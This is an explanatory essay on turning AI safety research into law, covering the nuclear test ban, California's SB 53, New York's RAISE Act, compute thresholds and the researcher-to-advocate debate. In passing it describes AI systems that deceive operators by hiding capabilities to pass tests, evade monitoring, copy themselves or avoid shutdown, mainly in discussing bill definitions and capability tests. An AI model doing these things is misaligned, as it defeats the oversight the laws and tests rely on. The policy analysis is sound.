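# Should AI safety research produce political proposals, and how do they fare against commercial opposition?

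## What does it mean to turn safety research into a political proposal?

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work consists of experiments on models, the trained programs behind chatbots. They test how well a model performs tasks useful for hacking or weapon-making, attack its safeguards as a criminal would (red-teaming), and look for signs that it deceives the people who supervise it. Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI governance study which rules and institutions could limit such risks. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, divides that field into work that clarifies problems, work that identifies options, and work that proposes specific policies.

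Some people in AI safety think research should lead to concrete political demands that many groups can support, even when the affected industries will fight them. That view depends on several assumptions about how research findings become law.

### From a finding to a demand

A finding is a statement of fact. A laboratory might report that a model can break into the control software of a power station. A recommendation adds what somebody should do about it, such as that developers should test for this ability before release. Nobody has to follow a recommendation. A company may add it to its frontier safety framework (its published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results) and may later remove it.

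A political proposal is a demand specific enough for a legislature or a group of states to adopt, such as a draft bill or a treaty article. In the power station example, it might read, "Any developer that releases a model above a given size without this test must pay a given fine." Whoever drafts that sentence must decide questions that a researcher can leave open, such as whom the rule binds, who runs the test, what counts as a release and how large the fine is.

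In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would cover systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that exempts small developers. Developers above it would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over, on request, their code, their training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines partly in terms taken from safety research. Alongside threats to critical infrastructure, its list of incidents includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", meaning that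 a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part in the tests could still release a model that did badly in them. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an online essay with discussion, argues that President Biden's executive order on AI had the same gap, because a company required to report its red-teaming results could have reported a risky model and then released it. Hawley and Blumenthal left the stricter rule for later. Their bill would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing.

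### A chain of five steps

A theory of change is a stated chain of steps by which people expect an activity to lead to a result. For safety research that aims at law, the chain has five steps: researchers establish that a danger exists, somebody drafts a rule against it, influential groups support the draft, a legislature or a set of states adopts it, and an authority checks compliance and punishes breaches.

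The finding can be wrong because the test misses the danger. A model that hides its abilities, as in the Senate bill's definition of scheming, looks safer in the test than it is, and a rule that relies on the test has the same error.

Safety research can fail to produce a proposal at all. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of essays by an advocate at the US campaign group Center for AI Policy, estimates that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate and that most of their research is too abstract to help in politics. It describes a backlog of "orphaned" policies, good ideas that nobody has worked out in detail and no politician champions. The ratio deserves some caution because it is the writer's own estimate and the series opens with an appeal for donations to the writer's organisation. The backlog is easier to check, since anyone can look for a draft text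 and a sponsor.

A coalition here means a set of groups that support the same proposal for different reasons. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill attracted the beginnings of one, with backing from two organisations that need not agree about the future of AI. MIRI is a research institute that worries about human extinction, and its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a step towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, spoke of national security, families and the workforce.

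Often, though, no common text exists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers who strike over AI clauses, residents who protest against a data centre and researchers who write about superhuman machines. A companion piece, Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, offers two ways to widen support. Advocates can persuade more people to care about AI safety, or they can accept the present level of interest and design proposals that also serve other political goals. The second option is easier for allies, but drafting is harder because the rule must serve both AI safety and the other goals.

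Procedural rules can let a minority stop a popular proposal from being adopted. A congressional committee can decline to vote on a bill, a governor can veto it, and in some international forums a single state can block a treaty.

A proposal also needs enforcement, which fails if breaking the rule costs less than obeying it. The Senate bill's minimum fine comes to about $365 million over a full year, and whether that deters a developer depends on how much the model would earn that year. An inspectorate without staff or access would fail too. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against relying on good intentions because companies under competitive pressure do not seem to adopt even the basic safety practices that everyone has known from the start.

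Every step has to succeed, so moderately good odds at each one multiply into poor odds overall. If each step had a 70% chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 17% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and real campaigns don't follow the steps in strict order. For example, drafters will remove a clause in advance if they expect it to lose them an ally, and the changes that enlarge a coalition can leave a rule that no longer addresses the original finding.

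### Three claims

The first of this view's three claims is that research should produce political proposals. *An Activist View of AI Governance* gives the main reason, which is that good policy ideas don't spread or become law on their own, and without dedicated advocates they have almost no chance against political opposition and inertia. Someone can accept this and still doubt that researchers should be the advocates, because a scientist who campaigns for a bill may lose the trust that made their findings useful to legislators.

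The second claim is that industries that profit from what a proposal would restrict will fight it. Commercial opposition means resistance from firms, investors and trade bodies that would lose money or freedom under a proposal. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a veteran campaigner, describes the public and experts on one side and corporations and governments on the other, much as in the struggle over climate change.

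People who hold this view treat autonomous weapons as the clearest case, because a ban takes away a company's product while a testing rule does not. But the most visible opponents are governments. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a push for binding rules. Those governments have military reasons for wanting the weapons that don't depend on lobbying by manufacturers. The case is evidence for this view only if it shows that firms influenced the outcome, and showing that they stood to lose is not enough.

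The third claim is that acting under opposition is better than not acting. It concerns contested proposals, which organised opponents will spend money and effort to defeat. Part of the claim's appeal is how much a successful proposal could reduce risk. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites tentative estimates by Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world roughly like today's and about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement. These are one researcher's judgements about an unprecedented event, and they cover the benefit of success but not the harm a failed attempt could do. Anton Leicht, a policy writer whom Transformer quotes, fears such harm. He expects a broad AI safety movement to "muddy the policy conversation through untractable or misguided proposals".

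### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. This definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law that governs armed conflict. The weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it applies force when the readings match a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly what it will strike (ICRC, 2026).

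The definition covers a close-in weapon system, the rapid-firing gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, when it runs in automatic mode. It excludes a remotely piloted drone because a human operator picks the target and decides to fire. The definition does not depend on artificial intelligence, so a landmine counts as a crude autonomous weapon. Software that suggests targets to an officer is excluded, however advanced it is and however quickly the officer approves.

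A ban on everything inside this definition would cover defensive systems that armed forces have used for years, mostly against objects such as missiles and supervised by someone who can intervene. Campaigners have proposed a narrower ban. The news outlet A News reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants states to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

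### The convention in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its bans and limits are set out in attached protocols. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), one protocol prohibits weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays. Others cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be another protocol. A group of government experts does the preparatory work, and the members meet every five years to review the convention, according to UNODA. A News reports that procedural disagreements prevented a formal review at the latest of these conferences, in Geneva in November 2026, and that the members extended the experts' talks for two years without a mandate to negotiate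 binding rules.

The members decide by consensus. *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) explains that this allows a single country to block a proposal, on procedure as well as substance. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for that year's meeting unless the other members restricted observers, which forced the delegates to meet informally. A campaign therefore gains little from additional supporters if one determined opponent remains. The alternative is a forum that votes, such as the UN General Assembly, but a treaty from there would bind only the states that chose to join it.

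### Federal law, state law and preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate a company. Preemption is the power of federal law to displace state laws on the same subject, and it rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes its forms. In express preemption, the federal law names the kind of state law it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers that federal law displaces a state law, either because federal rules cover the whole subject or because the state law conflicts with them. A conflict exists when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional power to protect health and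 safety, but it has applied that presumption inconsistently.

The wording of a preemption clause determines how much state law survives. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes one example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose original clause would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

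Technology companies generally want a single national standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can try out approaches that Congress may learn from. Federal preemption of state rules can also serve as a bargaining chip. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls it the industry's "long-standing ask" and describes a draft federal bill that would grant it in exchange for stronger safety rules.

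### Lobbying and super PACs

Lobbying is the attempt to persuade officials to make, change or drop a rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes CCIA using the usual methods. The group opposed a Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and wrote to ask for a veto in May. It also published an estimate, based on its own assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Safety groups also lobby using these methods.

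Election spending works earlier, by influencing who holds office. An ordinary political action committee (PAC) may take at most $5,000 a year from an individual and give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the form to two 2010 court rulings, which held that spending independent of a candidate creates no risk of corruption that would justify a limit. Because the spending must be independent, an advertisement that a super PAC plans with a candidate counts as a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. Super PACs must also register and file public reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

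Individuals, corporations and trade unions may give unlimited amounts to super PACs, but the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists exceptions, including foreign nationals and federal contractors. An AI developer without federal contracts can therefore use company money to fund a campaign against a legislator, but an arms manufacturer that sells to the Pentagon cannot, although its executives may give their own money.

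## Has technical safety research been turned into law before?

Parts of technical safety research have become law. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to publish and follow safety plans, in a format that researchers and companies worked out in 2023. It is harder to tell whether research caused those laws or only supplied their wording. The same question applies to the nuclear test ban, an older case in which scientists advised on a treaty that governments already had political reasons to want.

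### The nuclear test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive fallout turned up in rain, milk and children's teeth. Public protest made a test ban a political demand before anyone had settled how to verify compliance. The American government would not accept a ban that the Soviet Union could break in secret.

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out which explosions an international network could detect. An explosion in the air sends out pressure waves and leaves debris that aircraft can collect. Sound from an underwater explosion carries for thousands of kilometres. An underground explosion produces mainly a seismic signal, which can look like an earthquake.

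The experts proposed about 170 control posts on land and ten ships. They expected this network to recognise about 90% of the continental earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That left 20 to 100 events a year that nobody could classify from instruments alone, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

The underground estimate relied heavily on a single American test in Nevada in 1957. New tests in October 1958 gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and in January 1959 American negotiators announced that the network would leave many more events unexplained. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could weaken a bomb's signal by a factor of up to about 300 by exploding it in a huge cavity. Edward Teller and other opponents of a ban used both results.

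Negotiators still had several options, including a ban on all tests backed by inspections and a ban that exempted underground tests too small to detect. President Eisenhower proposed the second in February 1960, with the limit at seismic magnitude 4.75. Talks on a full ban stalled over the number of inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Seismology could not settle that difference. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies, while Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the American military chiefs supported a partial ban only if underground testing continued.

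The treaty that the three powers signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty provided for no inspectors. Detection explains much of why the treaty did not ban all underground tests, but so does fallout, because a well-contained underground test releases little. Only fallout explains the clause forbidding an underground explosion that spreads debris beyond the testing country's borders, whether or not anyone could otherwise have detected it.

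The technical work ruled out a complete test ban without inspections, because the United States would not trust one. It did not rule out the threshold ban Eisenhower had proposed, and the two superpowers signed a treaty of that kind in 1974, with a limit of 150 kilotons. The experts therefore influenced the scope of the 1963 treaty, but the demand for it came from elsewhere, and the choice among the remaining options was political.

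### From capability tests to company promises

The AI laws began with tests for dangerous capabilities. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested the model's ability to copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at these tasks. That May, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers run such tests routinely and use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

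AI developers wrote responsible scaling policies to settle in advance what they would do about a bad test result. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. Each policy requires the company to have specific safeguards in place before it proceeds with a model that has a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the policies as containing "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" when the required safeguards are missing. The companies chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results themselves.

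At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed a joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The pledge extended the practice to firms that had no such framework, but it gave no authority the power to enforce it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks, cites a tracker that graded how well the signatories kept their promises. The tracker gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

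### What the state laws kept

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside testers and the risks of models that the developer uses only internally.

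The "if" half of the 2023 policies appears in this list almost unchanged. The "then" half is much weaker. A developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but the law sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold a model back.

California also added duties that the voluntary policies lacked or left to each company. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. According to a late California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final text also omits an earlier requirement for annual outside audits from 2030.

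New York started with a bill that was further from the company policies. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing any model they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The central duty in the amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53 almost word for word, except that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter. New York also shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours and set up an office, funded by developers, to administer the law.

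Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that restored the audit requirement. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026; Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

The federal draft goes furthest. Under the 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies could no longer decide alone what to include. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order "suspending or restricting" its development, release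 or internal use. The draft thus restores the power to halt a model, which the state laws had left out, and gives it to the government.

| | Deadline for reporting a critical incident* | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
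| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028, on compliance | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Yearly on compliance; for the largest developers, also on adequacy | $1 million per violation per day |

*All four shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, set a 15-day deadline, as California does, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). By July, its sponsors had switched to the deadline used in New York and Illinois.

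### Compute thresholds

These laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are elementary calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The California and New York laws also count later rounds of training.

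The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. It suits them because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can test its abilities until it exists. It also exempts small firms and universities. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

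Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), objects that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One reason is that training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over two years. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or let a model compute for longer when it answers, which doesn't count towards the training total.

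Newsom raised a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 has the same limitation, and the legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets officials add smaller models they consider dangerous. CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the European one. The true numbers may be higher, because CSIS relied on outside estimates and developers often keep their training compute secret.

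The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold by regulation but not lower it. They would have to consider efficiency gains, but these gains can make smaller models dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

### What is a self-written plan worth?

Anthropic published the first of these policies, then rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer halt development for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Mengesha notes that an earlier change let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

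SB 53, in force since January, would have allowed the change even if the pledge had been in the framework the law requires. A developer may rewrite that framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its scaling policy voluntary.

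The duty to follow a published plan still has some value. A company that broke its own policy in 2024 did not have to explain itself to anyone, but New York's law penalises a large developer that fails to follow its framework. Misleading statements about compliance are also punishable. The laws cover developers that would not otherwise have written a plan.

They also give developers a reason to write vague plans. An outsider can show that a company broke a promise not to release any model that passes a particular biology test, but a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is almost impossible to break. Since the company chooses the words and pays for any breach, its lawyers will tend to prefer vague ones. New York discourages this by requiring detail, but the penalties are small either way. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large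 developer under SB 53.

Outside audits do more to verify that companies follow their safety plans than to make those plans stronger. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois rule as a step from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its plan must pass a company that followed a weak one. Existing plans look weak. In a rating by the research group SaferAI, cited by CSIS, the best company scored 34% for risk management maturity. The FRONTIER Act addresses this through its federal minimum and its check on adequacy. However, it defines adequate safeguards as those that keep a model's expected benefits above its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

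Other industries provide some evidence that mandatory planning works. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), studied about 31,000 American factories and 14 state laws that required plans for preventing pollution. Factories under such laws cut their toxic releases by more than factories elsewhere. But a regulator can measure toxic releases every year and notice when a plan is failing, whereas the AI laws concern disasters that may give no such warning.

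### Did research cause the laws?

There is strong evidence that research supplied the wording. In its findings, the California Legislature states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and the law gives that practice legal force. The definition of a critical safety incident is even more closely tied to research. It includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Legislators are unlikely to have thought of that exception unless somebody had told them that researchers deliberately set up situations in which a model might deceive them. New York copied the definition. The federal draft of June 2026 left deception out, and the July text put it back.

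Evidence that research caused the laws is thinner. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had carried SB 1047 through the legislature before the group existed. The experts may have shaped SB 53, and perhaps influenced the governor's decision to sign it, but they can't explain why Wiener first wanted a law. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy organisations, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, as SB 53's sources.

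The audit clause is a rough test of whether legislation follows experts' advice or companies' existing practice, because the two differed on audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had added annual audits specifically to carry out the group's recommendations, but they were removed before Newsom signed the bill. CSIS finds that across the state bills, too, the most demanding versions failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. Illinois is an exception, since its audit requirement survived.

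CSIS attributes the similarity between the laws to the movement of people as well as ideas. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the European code and the Californian experts' report. The same few companies commented on all the texts. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a clause came from research, company practice or another legislature.

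A better candidate for a technical result that influenced a government came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release after finding that it could discover software security flaws on a large scale. The Trump administration had until then opposed most regulation of frontier AI. CSIS reports that it was soon considering a mandatory government review before release, and a senior adviser spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". President Trump's June order made the review voluntary.

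## Should researchers write and promote proposals themselves?

Researchers supplied much of SB 53's wording, but a senator carried the bill through the legislature and advocacy organisations backed it. Two people who have led policy organisations argue that too few people in AI safety do this political work, and that some researchers should take it up.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), published *An Activist View of AI Governance* in 2025 under the name Mass_Driver. He based his estimate of about three researchers for every advocate on the websites of American organisations that work on AI governance, with some help from LinkedIn. He sorted their staff by job title, counting researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations, communications and engagement staff as advocates. He divided managers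 according to what their teams did. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one.

The count excludes technical safety researchers, civil servants and most professors. It also excludes CAIP's own ten employees, who Green-Lowe expected would soon need other jobs, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Counting CAIP's staff as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, and counting Epoch's as researchers would raise it to 4.0, so neither choice changes it much. The sorting is harder to check, because Green-Lowe decided who worked on AI governance by what he calls a "snap judgment" and shows the list only to people who ask for it with a good reason.

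Some researchers also brief politicians. Green-Lowe accounts for this by assuming that all researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professional advocates. Even under that assumption, there are nearly three researchers per advocate.

Green-Lowe thinks a ratio of three researchers to one advocate is wrong for this field, though it could be right for others. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site and advocates to builders. A surveyor who makes a thousand builders slightly more efficient is worth hiring, but if the site has only two workers, both should be putting up walls. In his view, only advocates change AI companies' incentives, and research helps by making advocates more effective.

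Green-Lowe's argument leaves out research that reaches companies directly, as the work behind the 2023 safety policies did. Green-Lowe could answer that a company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Research can evidently change company practice without lobbyists, but making the change last is harder.

### What researchers would draft

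Green-Lowe wants researchers to write the documents that a proposal needs, such as bills, amendments to company charters and letters for an official to sign. He argues that drafting exposes problems that a literature review misses. When CAIP wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office. CAIP considered NIST, the federal standards institute, but its employees said it was not a regulator and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

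Researchers who don't want to write bills can still make their papers more specific. Green-Lowe's example is a paper recommending that the Department of Energy hire three people to collect yearly reports on the location of certain AI chips, where a typical paper would suggest only that the government could track chips. Many research groups are charities, and American tax law limits how much they may lobby. Green-Lowe points out that they may still publish nonpartisan analysis that takes a position, provided they set out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view.

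Green-Lowe's list of eleven "orphaned" policies includes compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers. CAIP liked the idea but never settled how much cover to require. Someone would also have to decide which harms a policy may exclude and who pays if one enormous claim bankrupts the insurer. Green-Lowe suggests drafting a sample policy and asking an actuary to price it.

Green-Lowe's list also includes a ban on autonomous weapons. He wrote that at least 30 countries had called for one but that none seemed to have drafted a treaty, and he invited researchers to do it for them. In fact, Argentina, Ecuador, the Philippines and several other states had submitted a complete draft protocol to the group of experts in Geneva in 2023. This proposal, at least, lacked agreement among governments rather than a draft. The list records proposals that one well-connected advocate had not seen anyone develop,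 so others on it may also have been developed without his knowledge.

A reader of the series objected that a field should produce many more ideas than bills, because some ideas turn out useless or harmful and should be dropped. The reader thought only three of the eleven policies were both clearly good and urgent, and doubted insurance because an insured developer might take more risks, and a weapons boycott because it might not hold. Green-Lowe replied that he doesn't mind five or ten ideas for every draft, but objects to spending five or ten times as much labour on ideas as on drafting, since coming up with an idea should be quicker than drafting.

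The reply is reasonable, but his headcount doesn't measure that imbalance. He sorts people by job title, and some of the policy analysts he counts as researchers may spend their days doing the drafting he wants.

### What officials believe

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a think tank in Paris. In his 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he argues that the people who make AI policy mostly don't believe there is a catastrophic risk, and that most of the influential ones have never had a serious conversation about it. He divides their views into four levels:

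- Level 0: the official knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: the official is convinced that AI threatens human survival.
- Level 2: the official actively pushes for measures against that threat.
- Level 3: the official keeps pushing when it is costly or nobody else will.

Segerie wants advocates to move about 100 top decision-makers up this scale, along with roughly 1,000 advisers, officials and journalists around them. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0. In the US Congress, 40 members have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, according to a public tracker, and he counts about three at Level 3. His own estimates are impressions from meetings, mostly in Europe and international bodies, and he says he knows the United States less well.

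He also cites the ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate, and would like one advocate per researcher, or even three. He attributes the figure to Green-Lowe in a footnote, so both writers are relying on the same count.

CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. This search misses submissions that describe the danger in other words. A reader used a language model to check all the submissions and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or a similar concern. Segerie then used a model to reread 64 submissions already tagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. About nine of them mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. He kept his claim that fewer than 1% explicitly mention a threat to human survival, and added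 the 7% in a note.

Both figures may be right, but the 7% fits his argument about Level 0 better, because even a submission that never mentions extinction can show an official that serious people fear losing control of AI. Still, 7% is a small share for a consultation on governing AI.

Segerie discloses that his think tank does the kind of work he recommends and tells readers to "discount accordingly". His estimates of what officials believe most need that discount, because nobody else can check them. His best example of success is easier to verify. Samuel Buteau, working alone for the campaign group ControlAI, persuaded Canadian MPs from several parties to sign a statement on superintelligence, and Segerie credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings. Hearings raise awareness, but none of the MPs had to vote for a rule that would cost a company money.

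### The unsolved technical problem

Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, that is, how to get a system that is far more capable than people to reliably do what they want. If researchers stop working on that problem to work on politics, a government might one day be willing to require safe systems when no company can build one.

Segerie accepts that the problem is unsolved, but he argues that companies aren't using the methods they already have. He quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thinks that about 40 measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the danger. Shlegeris now expects companies to adopt fewer of them than he once did. Segerie also cites SaferAI's ratings, in which the best company scored 35% and a company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would score 59%.

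These ratings support both sides. Enforcement could close the gap between 35% and 59% without new research. The remaining 41 points are for practices that no company follows, and somebody may still have to work out how to do them.

Greenblatt's estimate of the benefit of political will has also shrunk. He now puts the takeover risk under a strong international agreement at about 19%, up from about 7%, while his figure for a world like today's is still about 45%. In a comment on the essay, he added that the reduction in risk depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan.

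Another commenter worried that advocates could promote the wrong tests. Many current tests are done before release and rely on the model staying much the same afterwards, so they could miss changes in a model that kept learning in use. Segerie replied that people would learn from incident reports and outside evaluations that a method had stopped working, and that companies won't share this information unless the law requires it. His answer works for laws that require companies to disclose what they find, but less well for a law that names a particular test, because legislators would have to notice the failure and amend the law.

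The dispute over whether researchers should move to advocacy is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Segerie wants research to continue, and says he cites one experiment in every presentation to policymakers because it shows that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. A critic who doubted that existing practices are good enough still thought a fair number of researchers below the top tier should move to advocacy if they have some talent for it.

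Talent for advocacy may be scarce. Green-Lowe himself thinks the best advocates are extroverts who read strangers quickly, and that people who choose research seldom have those traits. He adds that part-time advocates get too little practice and can't justify an office near Congress or expensive databases of staff contacts. These are better reasons to hire more professional advocates than to send researchers into meetings, though researchers could still help write the bills.

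### Raising the alarm without a demand

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the word "pessimization" for efforts that bring about the opposite of what their supporters want. His example from AI safety is the early campaign to warn people about powerful AI. He argues that the campaigners had little advice on what to do about it, and that much of the attention they attracted went into founding the companies now racing to build it.

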